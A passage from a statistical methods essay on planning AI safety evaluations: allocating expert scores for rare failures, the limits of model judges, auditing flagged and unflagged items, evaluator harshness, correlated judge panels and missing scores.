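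The pilot may also contain no failures. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, a pilot of 200 items has an 82 percent chance of this. The estimated variance would then be zero, so the A-optimal design would allocate no scores to that category, however large its severity weight. Relative-error weights would require dividing by zero. Using a pessimistic rate, such as the pilot's upper bound of 1.5 percent, is safer. Plain A-optimality would then allocate 132 scores to the rarest category.

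### Ceilings instead of weights

Teams that can't agree on weights may find it easier to agree on how much uncertainty they will accept in each category. The planner then looks for the cheapest design that meets every limit. Ioannidis, Merkouris and colleagues did this for European household surveys in *On a Modular Approach to the Design of Integrated Social Surveys*. They avoided maximizing information under a fixed budget because it was unclear how to define that information.

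Each ceiling becomes a minimum number of scores. One option is a ceiling *c* on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. For a failure rate this requires

*n* ≥ (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *c*²)

Keeping the relative standard error to 25 percent, which gives a margin of roughly plus or minus half the estimate, takes 16 scores at a harm rate of 50 percent, 144 at 10 percent and 15,984 at 0.1 percent. Most teams couldn't afford 15,984 scores. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compares absolute and relative precision and suggests about 200 samples for planning. That gives an error margin below 5 points for rates up to 10 percent, but if none of the 200 items showed the rarest harm, the upper bound on its rate would still be 1.5 percent.

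A mixture of ceilings is more practical. In the three-category example, the team might ask for an upper bound of 0.5 percent in the rarest category if no failures turn up, a standard error of 2 points in the middle category, and one of 4 points in the most common. These ceilings require 598, 225 and 157 scores respectively, or 980 in total. Tightening the first ceiling to 0.2 percent would require another 899 scores. The team should also plan for a failure in the rarest category, because even at a true rate of 0.1 percent, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one among the 598 items. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 0.8 percent.

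Ioannidis and colleagues also decide which modules go on which questionnaire. In their example, one survey asks 1,000 people three modules every quarter, and another asks 10,000 people a fourth module once a year, for a total of 22,000 module answers a year. Two of the quarterly modules need only 2,000 and 1,000 answers a year, and collecting no more than that reduces the total to 17,000. The new plan also gives both of those modules to some people who answer the fourth, so analysts can study how the answers are related. The method searches for such plans by making random changes to the questionnaires and calculating the cheapest sample sizes for each version. It occasionally accepts a more expensive version so that it doesn't settle on a plan that small changes can't improve but larger ones could.

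Their precision formula for a module uses only the answers to that module. If some missing scores can be estimated from correlated columns, fewer scores may be enough. Li and colleagues, who also minimize cost under precision requirements for the means, report substantial reductions in cost and in questions per person on European Social Survey data.

### Why a judge's flags save so few expert scores

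So far each category has relied on its own expert scores. A model judge can help, but rare failures limit how strongly its yes-or-no verdicts can correlate with the expert's.

Suppose experts would find 1 percent of items unsafe and the judge flags 10 percent. At best, the judge flags every unsafe item, so both say "unsafe" on 1 percent of items. The covariance is then 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.009. The standard deviations are 0.0995 for the expert and 0.3 for the judge, so the correlation is

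0.009 / (0.0995 × 0.3) = 0.30

Its square is 0.09, so with a random sample of expert scores, regression on the judge saves at most 9 percent of them, even though the judge has missed nothing. In general, when the expert's rate *p* is no higher than the judge's rate *q*, the largest possible squared correlation is *p*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *p*)]. For an expert rate of 1 percent, that gives:

| Share of items the judge flags | Largest possible correlation | Largest saving in expert scores |
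|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 4% |

When failures are rare, the saving is roughly the share of failures that the judge catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. A judge that catches 80 percent of failures, with half of its flags correct, saves about 40 percent.

The normal model has no such limit, so it allows a correlation of 0.8 between a column with a mean of 0.01 and one with a mean of 0.10, which is impossible for yes-or-no scores. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) gives the example of a light switch that is almost always on. Its position correlates only weakly with the light, although it controls the light directly. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, likewise found that correlations tend toward zero as events become rarer, even when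 the total sample grows.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can beat the limit. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that ordinary linear adjustment already reaches this limit for a yes-or-no judge.

Asking the judge to rate how suspicious each item is can help. Suppose it flags 2 percent of all items strongly and 8 percent weakly, and 40 percent of the strongly flagged items and 2.5 percent of the weakly flagged ones are unsafe. The overall failure rate is still 1 percent, but the possible saving rises from 9 to 32 percent, provided the analyst replaces each flag with the observed failure rate for its type.

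### Sending experts to the flagged items

The limit no longer applies when the planner uses the flags to choose which items the expert scores. In the same example, 10 percent of the flagged items are unsafe. If the expert scores *n* flagged items and nothing else, the estimated failure rate is 0.10 times the rate found among them, with a variance of

0.10² × 0.10 × 0.90 / *n* = 0.0009/*n*

A random sample of *n* items gives a variance of 0.0099/*n*, eleven times as much as scoring only flagged items. But scoring only flagged items works only if the judge flags every failure. If it catches half of them, the estimate will be near 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and scoring more flagged items will never reveal the error.

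Audits sometimes check only flagged items. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) studied add-on skills for AI agents that could be risky in combination. People checked 200 of the 47,075 cases that an automated method had flagged. That design can estimate how many flags are real risks, but not how many risks the method missed.

To cover both groups, the planner can treat them as separate strata. The best number of expert scores for each is proportional to the group's share of items times the standard deviation of its expert scores. The table applies this rule to 1,000 expert scores from a much larger stock, keeping the overall failure rate at 1 percent and the flagged share at 10 percent. The last two columns show how many times smaller the variance is than with a random sample.

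| Failures the judge catches | Best number of unflagged items to score | Gain with that number | Gain with 540 unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 241 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 512 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 610 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 754 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Missing 1 percent of the failures reduces the gain from 11.0 to 6.4, and missing 10 percent reduces it to 2.9. Unflagged items make up 90 percent of the stock, so even a very low failure rate among them adds a lot of uncertainty.

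The planner doesn't know in advance how many failures the judge misses, so the minimum for unflagged items should come from how large a miss the team could tolerate. If the expert finds no failures among *n* unflagged items, the 95 percent upper bound on their failure rate is about 3/*n*. Multiplying by their share of the stock gives the most that missed failures could add to the overall rate. To keep this below a tolerance *d*, the team needs

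*n* ≥ 3 × (unflagged share) / *d*

A tolerance of half a percentage point requires auditing 3 × 0.9 / 0.005 = 540 unflagged items. That is 0.6 percent of the unflagged items in a stock of 100,000, where 90,000 are unflagged, but it would be 6 percent in a stock of 10,000. A fixed rate such as "audit 1 percent of the unflagged items" can therefore audit more items than necessary in a large stock and too few to be safe in a small one. In the table, 540 is also close to the best number if the judge catches 80 to 90 percent of failures.

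Even if the judge misses 10 percent of failures, there is a 55 percent chance that none of the missed failures appear among the 540 items, so the team should report the upper bound as well as the estimate. If one appears, missed failures could add about 0.8 points to the overall rate, and the team should score more unflagged items. The same calculation can set the minimum for item-dependent rules like that of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

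Medical researchers have long used such designs. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces them to Tenenbein, who in 1970 chose the sizes of a cheap, fallible sample and an exact subsample by cost and precision. In *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, the aim is to estimate the share of cases that a test catches. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and the test catches 70 percent of cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. Then only 6.2 percent of the people checked should be test positives. Most of the checking goes to people who tested negative, because the missed cases are among them. To estimate how common the disease is instead, the stratum rule would make test positives about 13 percent of the people checked.

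When flagged items are few, the team can score all of them. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, do this with medical records that an algorithm has flagged, and add a random sample of *m* unflagged ones. If that sample contains *c* missed cases, and there are *N* unflagged records, the estimated total of missed cases is *N* × *c*/*m*. The estimated variance of this total is

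*N*² × (1 − *m*/*N*) × (*c*/*m*)(1 − *c*/*m*) / (*m* − 1)

In simulations, the method had much less bias than analyzing the reviewed records as if they were the whole set. Reviewing more of the unflagged records with higher risk scores helped when missed cases were concentrated there, but made little difference when the risk scores were weak. When the sample contains no missed cases, the variance formula gives zero, so the upper bound of about 3/*m* is again more useful.

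*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a continuous version of the same idea to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. The chance of selecting a post is proportional to its views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every post a chance of being selected, and the analysis corrects for the unequal probabilities.

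A language model then labels the selected posts, and its false alarms matter more than its misses. If 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half its positive labels are false. Dobi and colleagues correct for this, when necessary, with a standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false alarm rate)

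A small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the corrected failure rate a lot. In the earlier example, the judge flags 10 percent of items, catches every failure and has a false alarm rate of 9.1 percent, so the formula gives the correct failure rate of 1 percent. If the team believed the false alarm rate was 8.1 percent, the formula would give 2.1 percent.

### Models built for yes-or-no scores

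The normal approximation also gives poor intervals for rare failures. With one failure in 888 scores, its 95 percent interval runs from −0.11 to 0.33 percent, which includes impossible negative rates. An exact binomial interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.63 percent, so the upper limit of the normal interval is far too low.

The yes-or-no part of Jang and colleagues' zero-inflated model treats the questions as independent, so one question's answers can't help estimate another's rate. They can in a latent-trait model, which assumes that each item has an unobserved level of, say, dangerousness, and that an evaluator answers yes when this level plus some noise passes a threshold. The threshold is high for rare failures.

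The correlation between two questions' underlying levels can be much higher than the correlation between their yes-or-no scores. If the underlying correlation is 0.8, the scores have a correlation of 0.59 when both questions have failure rates of 50 percent, but only 0.37 when both rates are 1 percent. At the 1 percent rates, the largest possible saving from one column to the other is therefore 14 percent, while a planner who put 0.8 into the normal formula would expect 64 percent.

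The information matrix changes too. A pattern with two questions has four possible results (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), and one with four questions has sixteen. For each result *y*, the planner calculates its probability π and a list *g* of how quickly that probability changes with each threshold and each link between a question and the trait. The information from one row is

*M* = Σ *g g*′ / π, summed over the possible results

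The planner averages these tables over the patterns and inverts the result, as in the normal model. It then converts the variances of the thresholds and links into variances of the failure rates. The information now also depends on the failure rates. If observing the underlying level directly gives one unit of information about its mean, a yes-or-no score gives 0.64 units at a failure rate of 50 percent and 0.07 units at 1 percent.

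A latent-trait model can't add precision when there are only two columns of scores. It then has three parameters (two thresholds and a correlation), as many as the frequencies of the four possible score pairs can determine. With eight questions, a single-trait model can describe all 28 correlations with only eight loadings, one per question. This reduces the data needed if one trait explains the answers, but biases the estimates if, for example, privacy failures and dangerous instructions have different causes.

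*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the expert and judge without a latent trait, using three numbers: the system's failure rate, the judge's rate of catching failures, and its false alarm rate. An item that only the judge scores helps estimate the share of items flagged, which depends on all three. Thousands of such items can establish that the judge flags 10 percent, but not how many of those flags are false alarms. Estimating that requires expert scores on some of the same items.

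Graded scores may be a better use of an expert's time than yes-or-no scores. If severity followed a normal curve and 1 percent of items exceeded the failure threshold, estimating the curve's mean and spread would give the failure rate with nearly four times the precision of counting failures. But the estimate would depend on the shape of the curve's extreme tail, where there are few scores to check it. A cautious team could collect graded scores to find borderline cases and still count failures for the published rate.

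When the aim is to explain failures, the planner can spend less on the safe items. Chipperfield, Barr and Steel (2018), in *Split Questionnaire Designs*, studied regression models for yes-or-no outcomes and found that it can be easy to tell, before asking all the questions, how much a respondent will contribute to the model's accuracy. Skipping the remaining questions for respondents who would add little greatly reduced the burden and had a negligible effect on accuracy. Answers skipped this way are missing at random.

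When failures are rare, the items that add little information are mostly safe ones. Huang and colleagues found that the power to detect a relationship depends on the number of rare events, and that a small subset of the other observations gives nearly the same power as all of them. Suppose a team has found 100 unsafe responses among 10,000 and wants to know whether they tend to be longer or more persuasive than the safe ones. Scoring these qualities in all 100 unsafe responses and a random 500 safe ones gives 84 percent of the precision of scoring all 10,000, at 6 percent of the cost. The team still needs the original 10,000 yes-or-no scores to estimate the failure rate, because the share of failures in the smaller set is far too high.

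## Assigning evaluators who share errors

Survey theory treats rows as independent because each respondent fills in a separate questionnaire. In a safety evaluation, one expert may score hundreds of items. If that expert is harsh, all those scores are too high, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

Suppose danger scores have a total variance of 1. Differences between items account for 0.5 and differences in evaluators' harshness for 0.1. The other 0.4 is residual, such as lapses of attention and disagreements about particular items. Ten evaluators drawn from a large pool score 400 items, 40 each, with one score per item. The variance of the mean score is

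0.5/400 + 0.1/10 + 0.4/400 = 0.00125 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.01225

The formula for independent rows gives a variance of 1/400 = 0.0025, or a standard error of 0.05. The true standard error is 0.11, so a 95 percent interval based on this formula would contain the true mean only about 62 percent of the time. The table shows the effect of adding scores or evaluators.

| Design | Scores | Variance from items and residual | Variance from evaluators | Total |
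|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, 10 evaluators | 400 | 0.00225 | 0.01 | 0.0123 |
| 800 items, 10 evaluators | 800 | 0.00113 | 0.01 | 0.0111 |
| 4,000 items, 10 evaluators | 4,000 | 0.00023 | 0.01 | 0.0102 |
| 400 items scored twice, 10 evaluators | 800 | 0.00175 | 0.01 | 0.0118 |
| 400 items, 20 evaluators | 400 | 0.00225 | 0.005 | 0.0073 |
| 400 items, 40 evaluators | 400 | 0.00225 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |

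Only adding evaluators reduces the evaluator term. With 4,000 items and the same ten evaluators, the naive interval would contain the true mean only 24 percent of the time, because the interval shrinks as items are added while the real error hardly changes.

The evaluator term applies when the ten people represent a larger pool. If the published result is explicitly the average verdict of these ten, and each scores an equal random share of the items, their average harshness is part of the quantity being estimated, and the variance is 0.00225.

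### Evaluator effects in the design criterion

Harshness links all the scores that one evaluator gives, so the planner has to add up information by evaluator instead of by row. Let *M*ₖ be the information that evaluator *k*'s scores would carry if everyone were equally harsh. Let *E* be the covariance matrix of the evaluator effects, with a row and a column for each question. If no item has more than one evaluator, evaluator *k* contributes

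(*M*ₖ⁻¹ + *E*)⁻¹

and the contributions add up. In the example, *M*ₖ is 40/0.9 = 44.4, so each evaluator contributes 1/(0.0225 + 0.1) = 8.16. Ten evaluators contribute 81.6, and the inverse of that is 0.01225. One evaluator can never contribute more than 1/0.1 = 10, and the first nine items already give half of that.

If all *J* evaluators score the same mix of patterns, the criterion becomes

tr(*W M*⁻¹) + tr(*W E*)/*J*

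The first term is the budgeted criterion, calculated with variances and correlations that leave out harshness. The second term depends only on the number of evaluators. A planner can therefore choose the patterns as before and decide separately how many evaluators to hire.

Unequal workloads are harder to optimize. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which presents software for experimental design, notes that with a random effect of this kind the information is no longer linear in the design weights, so the usual convex formulation fails. The effect on the best design is generally small if the candidate designs are balanced. One solution is to weight whole workloads instead of single rows. *Designs for generalized linear models with random block effects* (2014) does this for blocks of observations, under models that also cover yes-or-no scores. If several evaluators share items, the workloads are no longer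 independent, and a computer has to search the possible layouts directly. *The design of selection experiments using a model-based approach* (2026) describes such a search.

Hiring and training also cost money. Suppose each new evaluator costs $60 and each score $3, so ten evaluators and 400 scores cost $1,800. The rule for uncorrelated columns gives the best number of scores per evaluator:

√(0.9/0.1) × √(60/3) = 13.4

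For the same $1,800, the team could hire 18 evaluators and buy 240 scores. This lowers the variance from 0.0123 to 0.0093 even though the team collects 160 fewer scores. If training cost $300 per person, the rule would give 30 scores per evaluator, and the original plan of 40 would have a variance within 2 percent of the minimum.

The evaluator variance is hard to estimate because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of evaluators in the pilot. Even if a pilot measured ten evaluators' harshness perfectly, the standard error of the estimated variance would be nearly half the variance. The planner should try a range of values, as with uncertain correlations.

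### What shared raters cost in practice

In Aroyo and colleagues' DICES data, all 123 raters scored all 350 conversations, so researchers can simulate many smaller studies by sampling from the complete table. The data also include annotations by trust and safety experts and flag 19 of the raters as unreliable.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used these data to simulate a comparison of two AI systems. The first system's answers were resampled human ratings, and the second's were resampled human ratings with 30 percent changed at random. A good study should detect that the first system is closer to the human ratings.

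One version of the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, so that no rater's habits affected every conversation. The other drew one set of raters and used it for every conversation. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value rose from 0.019 with new raters to 0.045 with the same raters throughout. When only 20 percent of the second system's answers were changed, 25,000 ratings were enough with new raters, but 50,000 were not enough with the same raters.

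The second data set has 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people rated for toxicity. The comments were grouped into batches of 20, and the same raters rated every comment in a batch, as is common in paid online work. Taking the batches into account raised the required budget from 500 to 2,500 ratings for four of the eight measures, including accuracy, and doubled it for three others. Because the simulation tried only a few budgets (250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), the apparent fivefold increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

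Pandita and colleagues recommend considering more raters for each item. This makes sense for measures that compare the spread of opinion on each item, some of which worked best with 100 raters per conversation. For a mean, it seems better to bring in new people and give them new items, because in the earlier table a second score on every item from the same ten people lowers the variance by only 4 percent.

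Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how a change of evaluators can hide a real change in a system. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored part of every batch, and a second joined in May. On the same batches, the second reviewer's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw average stayed flat, but the average adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month.

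A gap of 0.79 between two people implies an evaluator variance of about 0.31, three times the value in the worked example, though two people are far too few for a reliable estimate.

The second reviewer's harshness varied by question. The gap between the two reviewers was 1.40 standard deviations for delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, and the second reviewer flagged fewer critical failures. Correcting every question by the same amount would therefore have introduced new errors. The reviewers agreed most on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing, and least on matters of degree. A safety team might reduce evaluator variance by asking, for example, whether a response names a working ingredient rather than how dangerous the response is.

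### Who should score what

Suppose the 400 items fall into ten harm categories of 40 items each. The team could give each evaluator a whole category, or give each evaluator four items from every category. The variance of the overall mean is 0.01225 either way, but the category results are very different:

| | One evaluator per category | Every evaluator in every category |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a category's mean | 0.1225 | 0.0325 |
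| Variance of the difference between two categories | 0.2450 | 0.0450 |

When each category has its own evaluator, a team can't tell from the scores whether the evaluator is harsh or the category is dangerous. Evaluators' harshness cancels in the difference between the two categories' average scores if each of the ten people scores the same number of items from both. A team therefore shouldn't assign evaluators to only one harm category unless that category needs specialists. If it needs chemists, the team should use at least two and have them score some ordinary items. Those scores would show whether the chemists are harsher in general, but not whether they are harsher only about chemistry.

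The same evaluators should also score both systems in a comparison. Suppose there are 200 responses from each system. If five evaluators score one system and a different five score the other, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.049, of which 0.04 comes from the evaluators. If all ten evaluators score 20 responses from each system, the variance falls to 0.009. Using the same prompts for both systems would usually lower it further.

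Random assignment makes evaluators comparable within a batch. If they work in different months or on different sets of items, something has to link their scores. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all batches. In their study, the first reviewer worked on every batch, which linked the scores over time.

Evaluators don't all have to score every item. According to Linacre and Wright's work on rating scales, the scores only need to form a network that connects every evaluator to every other, directly or indirectly. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, each of 99 listeners rated four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous listener and two with the next, and the last listener was linked back to the first. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*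 describes a similar chain for examinations with too many candidates for every examiner to grade them all.

Errors in comparing two evaluators build up along the chain of evaluators that links them. Suppose ten evaluators share 90 items, each scored by two people. In a ring, each pair of neighbours shares nine items. Using only the shared items, the estimated difference in harshness has a variance of 0.08 for neighbours but 0.22 for evaluators on opposite sides of the ring. If instead each of the 45 pairs shares two items, the variance is 0.08 for every pair. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* uses a method of this kind, listing all the pairs and then allocating work to each in turn.

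Links are a safeguard that adds little variance. If 90 of the 400 budgeted scores are second scores, the study covers 310 items instead of 400, and the variance of the overall mean rises from 0.0123 to 0.0128.

### The reliability ceiling under one judge

When the same evaluators score both systems, their harshness cancels out of the comparison, but any favouritism toward one system remains. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared responses in pairs and found that model judges favoured systems from their own model family in all four families tested. Scoring more items won't remove this bias if the judge comes from the same family as one of the systems.

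Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variance of scores among its sources, including interactions like this one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to 350,000 judgments by model judges. When every judge scores every system on every item, the error variance of a system's average relative to the others is

*σ*²ₛᵢ/*I* + *σ*²ₛⱼ/*J* + *σ*²ₛᵢⱼ/(*I J*) + *σ*²ₑ/(*I J R*)

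Here *I* is the number of items, *J* the number of judges and *R* the number of times each judge scores a response. The first term comes from systems differing in which items they do well on, and the second from judges favouring particular systems. The third comes from effects specific to each combination of system, item and judge, and the last from differences between repeated runs. Item difficulty and judge harshness don't appear because they cancel when systems are compared.

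Reliability is the share of the variance in system averages that reflects real differences between systems. If *σ*²ₛ is the variance of those real differences, a single judge with an unlimited number of items has a reliability of

*σ*²ₛ / (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²ₛⱼ)

Adding items cannot raise it above this ceiling. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on the judges and how they score. The first three rows use prompts from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The last row comes from a separate, smaller test.

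| Scoring method and judges | Ceiling for one judge | Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| General 0–5 scale, all nine judges | 0.600 | 25 |
| General 0–5 scale, six current judges | 0.798 | 5 |
| MT-Bench's own 1–10 scale and reference answers, eight judges | 0.798 | 3 |
| Choosing the better of two responses, four judges | 0.986 | 1 |

The nine judges included an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a second copy of a current model running through another provider. Leaving out those three raised the ceiling from 0.600 to 0.798, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without a list of the judges. The second copy added almost no independent information, because its disagreement with the original was at most 5 percent of the disagreement between different current models.

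Anand advises spending on judges before items, but whether that is best depends on how many items there already are. The 25 judges in the first row assume 30 items and three runs, or 2,250 calls per system. By Anand's variance estimates, six judges scoring 60 items once each would also reach about 0.80, with 360 calls. With 30 items, differences between items account for nearly all the permitted error, leaving almost none for the judges. Anand's optimal plans also add both items and judges as the budget grows, from 30 items and four judges at 120 calls to 108 items and ten judges at 1,080.

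When judges only had to choose the better of two responses, the ceiling nearly disappeared. This test had just 11 systems after incomplete data were dropped, and the 95 percent interval for the ceiling ran from 0.934 to 1. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and this position bias varied a lot between systems, so the judge should see every pair in both orders. A safety team can use such comparisons to find out which system is safer, but they don't give a failure rate, because both responses may be dangerous or both harmless.

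Human evaluators have this problem too. In a data set of news summaries, experts' variance from favouring particular systems was 0.34 times the real variance between systems, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 times for model judges. Reliable scores can still be inaccurate. On the same data, going from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts' ordering only from 0.60 to 0.71.

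### Judge choice and the absolute safety rate

When the target is a system's failure rate rather than a comparison, an evaluator's harshness no longer cancels out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the choice of judge was the largest source of error in this case. Three model judges labelled 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with several wordings of the instructions and repeated runs.

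The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular items for another 16.7 percent. Differences between items within a harm category contributed 20.8 percent, and the wording of the instructions by itself less than 0.5 percent. The judges called 94 percent of the responses safe and disagreed mostly about borderline cases. Three judges are too few to estimate the variance between judges precisely, but the judge-related share stayed between 68 and 83 percent whichever judge Messing left out.

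Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. With the same budget, using fewer items and more judges would cut it by only 9 percent. The choice of judge can therefore be the largest source of error and still be expensive to average out.

Messing found the same problem as in the 400-item example when using votes on which of two chatbots gave the better response. Messing measured how often a 95 percent interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings. That rate had fallen to 78 percent by 2,000 matches.

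A judge whose scores correlate highly with human scores can still score much too high or too low on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve model judges graded student essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Calibrating against 30 to 100 human-graded essays corrected most of the error that calibration can remove. Asking the same judge repeatedly made its grades more stable but no more accurate. If a safety team already buys expert scores to correct a cheap judge, the correction removes the judge's constant harshness but leaves the mistakes that vary between items.

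### Nine judges worth about two

A panel of judges can reduce those mistakes if its members make different ones. Suppose each of *k* judges has errors with variance *s*², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *φ*. The variance of their average error includes *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

[*k s*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*φ s*²] / *k*² = *s*² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*] / *k*

Independent judges would have a variance of *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

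*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

The same formula applies to scores from one evaluator. In the 400-item example, two scores from the same evaluator have a correlation of 0.1, so 40 of them are equivalent to 40/(1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 8.2, independent scores.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges. Five judges already gave 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On two other data sets, the effective number was 2.35 and 2.48. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges gave only 1.97 to 2.23 effective judges on three such tasks. It also found that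 the effective number depends on the target, with the same panel giving 2.3 to 3.75 for estimating how human opinion was distributed.

Agreement between such judges is weaker evidence than it seems. In Kohli's main test, all nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On the other two data sets, the majority vote was worse than the best judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

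Kohli estimated that ten human votes are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew the votes from the pooled answers to each item, which leaves out the habits of individual people, so the estimate may be too high.

A judge's brand is a poor guide to whether its errors are independent of other judges' errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, which makes them equivalent to only 1.4. These three were far more accurate on general preferences (92 percent on average, compared with 63 percent for the ten), but they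 mostly made the same mistakes as one another.

Treating every vote as a separate observation can also create false findings. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons between two sets of responses and tested each one twice, once counting votes as separate observations and once counting items. In 28 percent of the comparisons on one category of prompts, only the test that counted votes found a significant difference. The share was 22 percent in another category and at most 2 percent in two others. The item should therefore be the unit of analysis, however many judges score it.

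### Which judge to add next

Adding a dissimilar judge usually helps more than adding another similar one. On general preferences, the errors of a leading model and an open-weight model had an average correlation of 0.07. Two such judges have an effective number of 1.87, while judges with a correlation of 0.56 cannot exceed 1.79, however many there are. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. On safety preferences, it rose from 1.96 to 3.11, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67.3 to 71.3 percent.

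But the effective number does not measure accuracy. On general preferences, the majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate (93.3 percent) than that of the mixed panel of eleven (91.5 percent). Low correlation can even be a warning sign. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on some pairs so that judges with a strong position bias counted as wrong. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20 percent, the effective number increased from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority decisions became less reliable.

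A planner who has expert scores can take accuracy and similarity into account together. Suppose the first judge's scores have a correlation *r*₁ with the expert's, a candidate's have *r*₂, and the two judges' scores have a correlation *r*₁₂ with each other. The share of the expert's variance that the best weighted combination predicts is

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

With plenty of judge scores, each expert score is then worth 1/(1 − *R*²) scores used without judges. In an invented example, the first judge has a correlation of 0.7 with the expert:

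| Panel | Candidate's correlation with the expert | Candidate's correlation with the first judge | *R*² | Worth of one expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | | | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| Plus a similar judge | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Plus a dissimilar judge | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 2.39 |

The dissimilar judge is clearly less accurate but adds four times as much. A simple majority vote would miss most of this benefit because it gives weak and strong judges equal weight.

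To estimate these correlations, all the candidate judges have to score the same items as the expert in the pilot. Kohli's effective numbers stabilized at about 200 items, but those judges were wrong on roughly a third of the items. If judges are wrong on only 3 percent of safety items, each will make about six mistakes on 200 items, too few to tell whether two judges share them. The pilot then needs more items, or a larger share of borderline ones, with weights to correct for how the team chose them.

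## Handling scores that go missing for reasons outside the design

Random assignment keeps a design's planned gaps harmless, but some requested scores may never arrive, with a probability the team did not set.

The table lists five common causes. A gap counts as missing at random only if the records cover everything it depended on.

| Cause | Usual type | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A person skips a distressing item | Not at random | Every item offered, who skipped it, whether they had opened it, and a severity score from a source that doesn't skip |
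| A model judge refuses or returns empty text | At random if it depends only on the prompt, its length and the judge; otherwise not | The request, the judge's version, the raw reply and the stated reason for stopping |
| A rule routes items to specialists | At random | The rule and the label it used for each item |
| A reviewer escalates items on a hunch | Not at random | A suspicion rating for every item, entered before the decision |
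| Only cleared staff may see an item | At random within a clearance level, if cleared staff score some of the items | Each item's clearance level and its chance of a score |

These records are a minimum. The data can't show that they are complete, because testing that would take the missing scores.

Hunches are harder to handle than routing rules, because a reviewer who escalates a response that "seems off" uses information that the data don't contain. Having reviewers rate their suspicion from 0 to 10 records much of that information. The team can then escalate every item rated 8 or more, a random 20 percent of those rated 4 to 7 and a random 2 percent of the rest, so that any scores left missing are missing by design.

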